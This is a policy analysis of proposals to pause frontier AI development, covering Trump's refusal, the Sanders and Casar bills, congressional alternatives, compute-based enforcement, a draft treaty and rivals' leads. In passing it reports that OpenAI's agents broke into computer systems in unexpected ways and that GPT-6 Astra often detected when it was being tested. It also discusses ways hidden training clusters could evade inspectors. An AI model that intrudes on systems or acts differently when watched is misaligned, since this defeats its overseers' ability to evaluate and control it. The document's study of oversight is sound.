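Chinese leaders talk about AI's dangers more readily than the Trump administration does, but they haven't offered to pause. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China asked governments to keep AI under human control and opposed forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI development. In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum that AI needs safeguards in the way a car needs working brakes, so that the driver can accelerate with confidence. Seven months later the Chinese government set a target for AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70% of the population by 2027.

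This helps to explain China's reaction when American companies called for a slowdown in September 2026. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media described the call as a US containment strategy. A government that already suspected the West of wanting to hold back its AI would probably have read any such proposal that way. But state media coverage is not a formal reply, and the Chinese leadership was willing to talk. When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Governments can use such a channel to warn each other of accidents without slowing down, though these two would probably need something like it before agreeing on a pause.

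### Trump's refusal and the voluntary accord

Within two days, Trump rejected the call by Amodei, Altman and Musk for an AI slowdown. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. He also described the push for a slowdown as a conspiracy that benefits China. A slowdown by American companies alone could help their Chinese rivals, but Amodei's plan ends with seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments, and he wants tighter limits on chip sales to China. Hsiao reported that European governments said that week that halting AI was not an option. Beijing also turned the idea down.

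Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump's allies dismiss the safety warnings as overblown or self-serving. Garekar thinks significant laws or global cooperation are unlikely before a major incident.

Trump repeated his refusal at the United Nations on 22 September. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He also said that US government documents would now call AI "super intelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake, so he seems to have meant AI in general when he promised to encourage superintelligence. The next day, the heads of two leading AI companies told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down and asked governments to agree on safety rules (Scripps News, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).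 *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with Xi's position. After Xi's visit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

Days later, though, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI company. It mainly commits them to internal and external safety audits, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal monitoring team by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with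 signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Some of those controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The published milestones don't require the companies to stop training if an auditor finds a problem.

### The bills of Bernie Sanders

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has made the most sustained attempt to turn the call for a pause into law. His Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (March 2026), would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws that required government approval of AI products before release, gave workers a share of the economic gains, and prevented new data centres from raising consumers' electricity bills. Congress would also have to end the moratorium expressly.

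Companies could still train new models in their existing data centres, so the bill would slow AI development more gradually than a ban on training would. They could not stockpile chips in new American data centres while they waited, though, which would limit the compute overhang. The bill would also ban exports of chips for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country requires AI companies to share their wealth, so the export ban would probably cut off American allies as well as China.

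Sanders argued for the bill by quoting people it would restrict. He quoted the 2023 letter, the 2025 statement on superintelligence, and a prediction by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, that AI would automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. He also cited Hassabis and Amodei, who had said they would support a pause or slowdown if others joined in. That condition matters because the bill would bind only the United States and rely on the export ban to influence everyone else.

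In August Sanders asked Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg to keep their promises. OpenAI had said that if its AI reached a "critical" level of capability, it would halt further development until strong safeguards were in place. Sanders wrote that AI had reached that level, that it was "not too late to avoid disaster", and that senators would act if the companies did not. OpenAI soon agreed about the level, at least for cyberattacks, and on 1 September it classed its new model, GPT-6 Astra, as critical, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). It judged that its safeguards were good enough, and two days later it began releasing the model with the most dangerous abilities restricted. The pledge does little to constrain OpenAI, because the company itself decides whether its safeguards are strong enough.

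On the day of the release, Sanders posted "Pause AI Development NOW" on X. According to NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026), he based the appeal on the July attack by OpenAI's agents and quoted messages they had sent one another. Unlike a forecast, an incident that has already happened doesn't expire, and legislators can investigate it.

He and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The pause could therefore end before anybody had solved alignment. After the pause, companies would need a federal charter to build advanced AI and federal approval before releasing each model. People who broke the ban could go to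 prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their charters and have to hand over their technology for destruction.

The scope of the permanent ban depends on how the law defines superintelligence, and the sponsors' definition is surprisingly broad. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes any AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that can easily be modified to do so. That is closer to most definitions of AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at Astra's release that the model might qualify as AGI, so the ban could arguably cover a model already on sale. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes further criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, which METR's study suggests Anthropic's models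 already have. Casar assured the public that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", but a court applying the summary's wording might find that the ban covers it.

Sanders compares a future agreement with China to the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. The bill would make such an agreement official US policy. Current staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, but the Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), considered it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill hasn't moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee that month, Gioino (2026) reported on 2 December in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. Sanders made that declaration in a Senate speech the same day, but it had no legal effect because only the president can formally declare a national emergency.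 He plans to reintroduce the bill in January.

### Congress since the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. From January they will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Until then Republicans keep their majorities in the current Congress, which has passed no law on AI safety since the election.

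On 22 November, Representative Yassamin Ansari said that Congress's top priority must be to rein in the AI laboratories, pause advanced development and ban superintelligence, Common Dreams reported. She also said this couldn't wait until 2027, so she was asking Republican leaders to pass within six weeks the kind of bill they had left in committee for two months.

Members of Congress have taken smaller steps. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which will advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions. Democratic committee leaders in the House asked five companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. After a security scandal at Nvidia, House leaders of both parties backed limits on chip sales to China in the annual defence bill. Congress is therefore closer to restricting China's chip purchases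 than to pausing American AI development.

Even in the new Congress, a bill for a pause would need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats will have. Overriding a Trump veto would take two thirds of both houses, or 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if every member voted and every Democrat agreed. But not every Democrat agrees. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* reports that they differ over licensing, liability and taxes, and that many AI proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections.

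Sanders will probably chair a Senate committee, but not the one that has his bill. The likely chair of the Commerce Committee, Maria Cantwell, prefers federal safety standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports. Her Democratic colleagues are also drafting alternatives:

| Proposal | When development would stop | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | At once for advanced AI, until a new department has written rules; superintelligence permanently | Congress |
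| Human Control Over AI Act (planned by Ro Khanna) | At once for models capable of recursive self-improvement, until federal safeguards exist | Congress |
| FRONTIER Act (Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan) | When a model presents "an imminent catastrophic risk" | The secretary of commerce |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran) | When an AI system causes certain catastrophic incidents | The secretary of homeland security |

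The FRONTIER Act is the most likely of the four to give the government real power to stop AI development. It has sponsors in both parties, and the commerce secretary could suspend a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release, which is similar to the power Amodei wants regulators to have. But Trump's secretary would have to use this power against an industry that Trump has promised never to hold back. Trahan is rewriting the bill to add audits of recursive self-improvement, and Obernolte, her Republican co-author, hasn't agreed to the changes.

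Irreplaceable, a new advocacy group, started a seven-figure campaign in December to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give a slow Congress enough time to write good laws. But Congress would first have to find the votes for a pause while members still disagreed about the details. The quickest limits on AI have come from voters, who passed over 40 local and state measures in November to restrict data centres, by Crowell & Moring's count. These measures restrict buildings rather than training, and a company can often build elsewhere.

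### What officials have concluded from short timelines

Officials have used the same forecasts to support very different policies. In May 2025, for example, von der Leyen argued for a more flexible EU budget by saying she expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026 rather than around 2050.

| Official | Date | View of the time left | What it supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal | July 2023 | The worst dangers may be two years away | A new regulator, without a pause |
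| Von der Leyen | May 2025 | AI approaches human reasoning in 2026 | A more flexible EU budget |
| Greene | June 2025 | Nobody knows what AI can do in ten years | Keeping state AI laws |
| Sacks | August 2025 | No rapid take-off is happening | Light regulation |
| Ansari | November 2026 | Congress can't wait until 2027 | A pause and a ban on superintelligence |
| Sanders | December 2026 | AI smarter than people may come "in the very near future" | A pause and a ban on superintelligence |

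Officials who reject a pause rarely argue that it would come too late. Trump and Vance object that a pause would benefit China, and Sacks doubted that AI was about to improve itself rapidly. Sacks's objection is easier to test, because METR and others can measure how much AI is speeding up research. China has not been offered an agreement, and nobody can show in advance whether it would keep one.

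Sanders told the Senate that "most scientists" believe AI could become smarter than people very soon, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). He overstated the agreement behind his forecast, since the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI decades later than that. Some of those experts may still think AGI could arrive early, and the case for a bill to prevent a catastrophe depends only on that possibility. By claiming a consensus, Sanders gave opponents an error they can easily correct without answering the case for the bill.

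## Could a pause be enforced in the time left?

Even if Congress found the votes for a pause, officials would still have to detect breaches and stop them. Within one country they would need:

- legal authority to halt a training run
- an agency with staff
- a register of large clusters, which are groups of AI chips wired together to work on one task
- inspectors who can enter the buildings
- ideally, checks on where each chip is, and chips that limit their own use

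A pause that covers several countries also needs a treaty. In earlier cases governments have acted within days or taken more than a decade.

### How long stopping has taken before

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday in June 2026, and the model was offline by Friday. In *Emergency Pod*, Schneider (2026) traced this to a private letter from the US Commerce Department restricting foreign access to the model, apparently because someone had found a way round its safeguards. The department could act in days because export rules already gave it the power. It is much less clear that those rules would let it stop a company from training a model for its own staff in the United States.

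The FRONTIER Act would let a new under secretary of commerce order an emergency shutdown. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz pointed out that if this official had no interest in enforcing the law, nobody else could, because the bill would also permanently bar the states from acting.

Writing a new law can take years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force in August 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission could fine those developers only from August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. Legislators chose to make two of those years grace periods, so they could have moved faster in an emergency.

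Scientists have stopped much faster than that without any law. In June 1973, biologists at a conference raised the alarm about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genes from different organisms. A committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg met in April 1974 and three months later published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. Scientists held off without enforcement until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with safety rules graded by risk. But the field was small, its members knew one another, and hardly any money was at stake. Only a few companies build frontier AI models, which makes a pause easier to arrange, but each has investors who expect it to keep going.

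Treaties are slower, partly because governments have to ratify them after signing. Ireland proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958. The United States and the Soviet Union presented matching drafts in 1967, governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and it took effect in 1970. The treaty could rely on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had existed since 1957. Even so, inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq, a treaty member, had been running a secret weapons programme while they checked its declared sites. Governments did not agree to give inspectors wider powers until 1997.

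The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, went much faster. Formal talks began in December 1986, governments signed in September 1987, and the first limits applied from July 1989, 31 months after the talks opened. Few companies made the chemicals, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Chemical companies could also expect to sell substitutes. AI chips come from even fewer factories, but the companies that lose by a pause on training would have no obvious substitute to sell. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

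The American government has few people to run any of this. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, its office for testing AI, has about $10 million, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the slowdown they favour would be impossible to carry out without preparation now. They aren't sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm, so they have little reason to exaggerate how much preparation it needs.

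A register of large models and computing clusters could start sooner. Biden's order of October 2023 gave officials 90 days to begin collecting reports on them, but a permanent rule for regular reporting was still a draft when Trump revoked the order 15 months later.

The times below are rough estimates based on these cases and on the state of the technology. Much of the work can overlap.

| Part | Crude version | Full version |
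|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Days to weeks, under a power that already exists | Months for a new law with the votes behind it; five years at the EU's pace |
| Agency with staff | Weeks, with borrowed staff and outside evaluators | One to two years to recruit and train |
| Register of clusters | Three months, for data centres already known | A year or more, for small clusters |
| Inspection | Weeks, at companies that agree to it | Two years or more, since foreign sites need a treaty |
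| Chip-location checks | Months, if software can add them to chips already sold | Several years, as new chips replace old ones |
| Chips that limit their own use | Not available in time | Three to four years |
| Treaty | None | Two and a half years (Montreal) to twelve (nuclear) |

### Why a large training run is hard to hide

Rules about chips are easier to enforce than rules that depend on testing a model, because a model may behave differently when it knows it is being tested, and a data centre can't. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested.

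The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian told Nautilus that training Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas larger than Central Park. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written at the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with human extinction, considers a much smaller site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. These draw about 10 megawatts and give off as much heat, so operators usually install rows of cooling towers. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of US commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have even one cooling tower, so the site stands out from above. The researcher Joshua Clymer tested software that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every one above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four of the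 smaller ones.

Smaller clusters are hard to tell apart from ordinary facilities. A thousand H100s can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or a supermarket, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre container. Electricity records are of limited help even for larger sites, because a steady load of 10 megawatts could also belong to a paper mill or to one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that US officials have counted. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore concluded, in their forum post *Is a pause enforceable?*, that a pause seems enforceable as long as a forbidden training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They admit that this figure rests on one analysis of public data and that a larger cluster might go undetected if somebody deliberately hid it. Intelligence agencies may also be able to find smaller ones.

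Paper records cover more chips than satellite images do. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings for only 15%. Of the other 4.5 million, Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect further tracing to leave about a million unaccounted for. Krueger (2026) claims in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that governments could locate more than 99.9% of existing chips, which would leave at most about 20,000 unlocated.

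An Astra-sized run needs 100,000 chips, so a million missing chips would be enough for ten runs at once, while 20,000 would not be enough for one. Fithian is optimistic because chips are expensive, and a business that buys $10 million worth declares them to the tax authorities to get the deduction. Tax records work well for tracking the chips of honest companies but are much less useful for finding smuggled chips or those a government is hiding. Krueger, who runs a nonprofit that warns about AI, is also estimating what determined governments could find, and no government has tried.

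### Telling training from ordinary use

After finding a data centre, inspectors would still need to tell whether its chips were training models or running existing ones for customers, as most would continue to do during a pause. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step and constantly exchange results, so their power use and network traffic follow a different pattern from those of chips serving customers. Inspectors could measure both from outside the chips, install tamper-evident cameras, and rerun a sample of the declared work on computers they trust to see whether the results match.

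Nobody has yet shown that these methods work against an operator who is trying to cheat. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, lists three measures, any one of which might slow hidden training substantially:

1. The operator proves that declared work accounts for more than 95% of the chips' computing.
2. Inspectors have the chips' memory wiped every few minutes, which destroys the partial results that training builds up.
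3. Inspectors recompute so many of the outputs that less than 0.01% of the data leaving the chips could be hidden messages from one part of a training run to another.

Its author knew of no prototype that met any of the three thresholds.

Chip-location checks are simpler. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key built into it. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so a reply that comes back within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 1,000 kilometres away. This can show that a chip sold to Texas is not in Asia, but it can't reveal what the chip is computing. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on advanced AI chips, passed a House committee in March 2026, according to Daily AI News' *Chip Industry Week in Review*.

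To enforce a pause, some designers want chips that stop working unless a regulator regularly renews a digital licence, or that can't exchange data fast enough for large-scale training. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Samar Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and wrote that engineers had largely not examined the ones that policy proposals rely on.

If every other check fails, inspectors can have the chips switched off and confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable, and it needs no new technology. It would also cut off customers, so governments would be reluctant to use it for long.

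All these checks apply only to chips that inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that they can't rule out progress in secret data centres. Iraq exploited the same weakness in the nuclear treaty.

### What cheaper and scattered training would do

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, and the highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher, a colleague there. A fast rate supports their case for acting soon but also makes a halt harder to enforce.

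Suppose a run like Astra's takes 100,000 chips today, and someone breaking the pause wants to repeat it in the same four to six months on a smaller, hidden cluster. The table shows how long it would take for that to become possible, treating all chips as equal.

| Hidden cluster | From the outside | If the requirement shrinks 3 times a year | If it shrinks 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | Satellites would probably find it | 2.1 years | 7 months |
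| 1,000 chips | Like a hospital or supermarket | 4.2 years | 13 months |
| 100 chips | Like a shipping container | 6.3 years | 20 months |
| 16 chips | Like any server room | 8 years | 26 months |

Few people would expect the fastest rate to last for years, and a pause would slow research by limiting experiments. Repeating Astra would only match a model that already exists, and going beyond it would take more computing, which would give inspectors more time. But chips also improve, and a patient cheat could run a small cluster for two years instead of five months.

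Nuclear inspectors use "breakout time" to mean how long a country would need to build a bomb if it broke its promises. *AI breakout time* applies the idea to a pause. Existing models help build their successors, so a cheater that starts with a more capable model would build the AI that the pause forbids sooner. The more capable AI is when a pause begins, the less time inspectors have to catch a violator.

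Developers can also split one training run across many sites. This slows training because distant machines take longer to exchange results, but researchers are finding methods that need fewer exchanges. If these methods improve enough, a developer could evade the rules by combining clusters that each fall below the legal limit. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the permitted cluster size, or asking internet providers to watch for suspicious transfers, although he admits that a skilled developer might disguise the traffic.

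Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) assumes that someone will get round any single point of control. It recommends adding limits on who can use powerful models and checks on customers who rent chips through the cloud. These measures make cheating harder, but those that depend on cloud companies don't stop a cheat who owns the chips.

Counting training compute also misses abilities that models gain after training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that rules based on the scale of pretraining were becoming less effective as companies turned to reasoning models. The most serious case is a model that can do AI research by itself. According to Barnett, a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run, so once such a model existed, inspectors would have to monitor its use on very small clusters. They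 could classify every request to spot forbidden research, but only on computers they were allowed to monitor. A halt is therefore much easier to enforce before such a model exists.

### The limits in the draft treaty

In November 2025 Barnett's institute published a draft treaty meant to deal with most of these problems. A coalition led by the United States and China would hold training far below today's frontier. It sets these thresholds:

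- a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4
- a ban on further training of an existing model beyond 10^23 operations
- monitoring of training runs above 10^22 operations
- a requirement to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a monitored data centre

Governments would also track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that makes AI more capable or makes scattered training easier. People could keep using existing models. Other proposals set much looser limits. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals with a compute limit, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

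The treaty's figures are reasonably consistent with each other. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so 16 running continuously would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring could therefore break the ban only very slowly.

The trouble is undeclared clusters above the limit. A hundred H100s hidden in a container would pass 10^24 operations in about four months, and 10,000 would pass it in little more than a day. Satellites can't reliably find the smaller cluster and might miss the larger one if its owner disguised it. The treaty would therefore have to depend mainly on records, informants and control of the chip factories.

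Low limits give inspectors time, though, because breaking the ban doesn't immediately produce a dangerous model. Astra's training probably took about a thousand times more computing than the treaty allows. With today's methods, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need roughly three to five years to match it, and its operators would have to keep it secret the whole time. A ceiling at Astra's level would give much less warning, because the first clear breach would already be a model more capable than any other.

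That time shrinks as methods improve, so the treaty also restricts research. Barnett thinks governments would need some restriction on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. Inspectors could interview researchers regularly. Few people can advance the frontier, so colleagues would notice if some of the best disappeared into a secret programme. But interviews won't reveal what an AI researcher is doing, and governments may refuse to open classified projects. Checking research is the least developed part of the treaty.

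Controlling the factories is the most promising part of enforcing a pause. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. According to PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, each machine costs about $200 million, needs a Dutch export permit and has a remote kill switch. Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments to be able to follow every new chip to a monitored building. If governments did this, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began.

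### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026 a team of 26 researchers proposed a pause built into the chips themselves. It has three steps:

1. Factories stop making chips that can train frontier models.
2. They make inference-only chips instead, which run approved models.
3. As the new chips become plentiful, governments phase out the old ones.

Until the third step is complete, governments would register the old chips and check that nobody trains models with them. Training repeatedly changes a model's weights, so a chip with the weights built into its circuits can't do it. Other inference-only designs would leave out operations that training needs. Krueger, a co-author, points out that both kinds of chip would be useless for making new frontier models even if somebody stole or smuggled them. This would reduce the burden on inspectors.

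Such chips exist on a small scale. Taalas, which AMD bought in August, makes a chip called the HC1 that has a Llama model with eight billion weights built into it. The chip produces up to 17,000 tokens, or pieces of words, per second, according to reports cited in *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026). The largest models that companies publish have roughly a hundred times as many weights. The economist Barry Eichengreen, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, who helped write the plan, wrote in Mint that few companies want hardwired chips now because models go out of date so quickly. A pause would remove that drawback. They also propose international research sites where scientists could use training-capable chips openly.

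A pause might cost less than people expect. When company heads called for a slowdown in September, Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis expected no "material slowdown" in revenue from a pause, since companies could keep selling access to current models (L.A. Times, *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, 2026). Shareholders in chipmakers were more worried, and Intel's shares fell 6% that day.

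The authors say a pause of this kind could last "a decade or more", depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. Suppose the model they want to prevent needs ten times Astra's computing, or a million chips for about five months. That run would still need 10,000 chips in ten years only if the requirement shrank by a factor of no more than about 1.6 a year, roughly half the slowest estimate Barnett cites. If the requirement shrank threefold each year, it would fall to 10,000 chips in a little over four years. A decade is plausible only if the pause also slows research greatly or if inspectors learn to find much smaller clusters. The authors accept that cheating gets easier as algorithms improve, and hope that governments will resist because they would lose more in the long run if the agreement were broken.

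Replacing training-capable chips with inference-only ones would take several years. Governments could stop production of training-capable chips almost at once, but the 20.2 million already made are enough for about 200 Astra-sized runs at the same time. Factory capacity limits how fast they can be replaced, and adding capacity takes years, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). If the number of chips in use has been doubling every year, factories made half of them in the past year and would need two years to replace them all at the same pace. Designing and testing an inference-only chip for frontier-sized models could add one or two years, for a total of three to four. Each inference-only chip does more work, so fewer might be enough, but governments would still have to persuade owners to give up working equipment.

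The hardwired plan can make a pause last longer but can't make it start sooner, because during those years it depends on the same registers and inspectors as any other pause. Fithian told Nautilus that the verification tools "are still being developed" and would take time to become solid. He is reassured that inspectors would be looking for cheating on a large scale, since nobody could easily divert 100,000 chips for months while pretending to serve customers.

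### A worked schedule

Suppose governments decide today to pause AI. For a quick pause, the American government would order about half a dozen leading companies to stop training and use their chips only to serve customers, a rule the AI Futures Project proposed as a stopgap. For a verified pause, the United States and China, if both are willing, would negotiate at the pace of the Montreal Protocol.

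| Month | Quick crude pause | Verified international pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Officials issue an order under an existing power, or the companies agree to stop | Talks open |
| 1 | The companies end large training runs and list their data centres | Engineers begin testing verification methods at volunteer sites |
| 3 | Evaluators check the listed sites, and the pause is in force | Each government starts counting its chips |
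| 12 | Officials renew the order | Governments sign |
| 24 | Officials renew the order again | Enough governments have ratified, and they exchange registers of clusters |
| 30 | The treaty replaces the order | Inspectors are in place, and the pause is in force |

The quick version needs few inspectors, since METR studied Anthropic with about two and a half staff. The verified version needs many more. Koopmanschap and Barten use an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Checking those alone would be comparable to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors about 1,300 sites. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres are larger than 0.1 megawatts, about the size of a cluster of 100 H100s.

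The lead times, L in the earlier formulas, are therefore three months and 30 months. Setting them against three arrival dates for dangerous AI gives:

| Arrival without a pause | Quick crude pause | Verified pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Starts 9 months before | Starts 18 months too late |
| 3 years | Starts 33 months before | Starts 6 months before |
| 10 years | Starts nearly 10 years before | Starts 7 and a half years before |

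If dangerous AI is a year away, only the crude pause can begin in time, and it has to last until the treaty is ready. Nine months of work would remain when the pause starts, and the treaty would take effect 27 months later, so the pause has to cut progress to a third of its normal speed or less. A complete stop at every leading company would easily do that, but an order that left foreign developers or hidden clusters unrestricted might not. A rule that halved the speed would let the AI arrive at month 21, nine months before the treaty took effect. This calculation assumes steady progress, which Gan's model of AI speeding up its own development gives good reason to doubt.

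If dangerous AI is three years away, a treaty that moved as fast as the Montreal Protocol would take effect with six months to spare. A six-month delay before the talks, or a slow ratification, would use up that margin. Starting the crude pause at month 3 would protect against both, but companies would lose up to 27 months of training that an on-time treaty would have allowed. People who doubt the forecast will object to that loss. Officials could reduce it by preparing the pause order now and issuing it only if the talks fall behind.

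With ten years left, governments could wait seven and a half years before opening talks and still finish in time at Montreal's pace, but at the pace of the nuclear treaty they would already be two years late. Waiting also makes enforcement harder. If the computing requirement shrinks by a factor of three each year, then in seven and a half years a run like Astra's will need about 26 chips, and inspectors would have to search every server room. AI that is ten years away presumably needs either far more computing than Astra did or new ideas. If it needs more computing, the clusters will stay large and easy to spot for longer, but if it needs new ideas, counting chips may not help.

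Some preparation is worth doing whichever of these dates is right. Fist and colleagues recommend that governments build their own expertise and speed up verification technology now, and choose measures that impose little burden if the danger turns out to be small. A register of clusters and a few working prototypes could take months off the longer schedule. If the shortest forecasts are right, the register and prototypes would still be unfinished when officials needed them, and a crude pause would have to rely on the data centres that are already well known.

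## Would a pause hand the lead to rivals?

A side that pauses while its rival carries on loses some of its lead. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, raised this objection to the 2025 statement on superintelligence. According to Moral Weights' *The Selfish Moratorium*, he wrote that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He cited Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

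The objection that a pause would hand the lead to rivals is strongest if the decisive system is only months away. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to give whoever builds it a decisive military advantage. In Situational Awareness he adds that every month of lead will matter for safety too, because in a close race both sides would abandon caution for fear of losing. On this view, a country can use its lead to work on safety when the danger is greatest, but a country that pauses early will have used up that time before then.

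Under the runaway schedule that 80,000 Hours described, a lead of a few months could amount to years of progress. Two years' worth of progress takes one year at first and half as long each time after that. Measured at the old pace, a rival following the same path nine months behind would trail by a year and a half of progress at the end of the first year, and by five and a half years of progress ten and a half months later. If the leader then stopped for a year, the rival would catch up after nine months and finish the remaining steps before the leader restarted. Nobody knows whether progress will compound like this, and the rival would need enough chips to keep up. But someone who believes in the schedule has good reason to fear a long stop by one side.

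### How large the leads are

On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that the American frontier companies are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, WPXI reported. Both figures are upper limits, and he did not publish the calculations behind them.

Epoch AI measures the lag between groups of models by comparing when they reach the same score on its capabilities index. In January 2026 it found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models of any kind by an average of about three months. Neither figure includes unreleased models inside American or Chinese companies, so the true gaps could be larger or smaller.

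| Lead | Size | Source | Share a six-week stop uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One American company over another | A few months (three, for this sum) | Amodei, November 2026 | 46% |
| American companies over Chinese models | At most six to 12 months, usually | Amodei, November 2026 | 12% to 23% |
| American frontier over Chinese models | Seven months on average | Epoch AI, January 2026 | 20% |
| Best models over open-weight models | About three months on average | Epoch AI, October 2025 | 46% |

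A one-year stop would use up every lead in the table. A leader that stops alone can delay the dangerous system by no more than its lead, because whoever is second would build it anyway. That means a delay of a few months for one company, and perhaps six to 12 months for all American companies together.

Anthropic has given up part of its lead before. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime and became far better known, but Anthropic still became one of the leading companies. In 2026 Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

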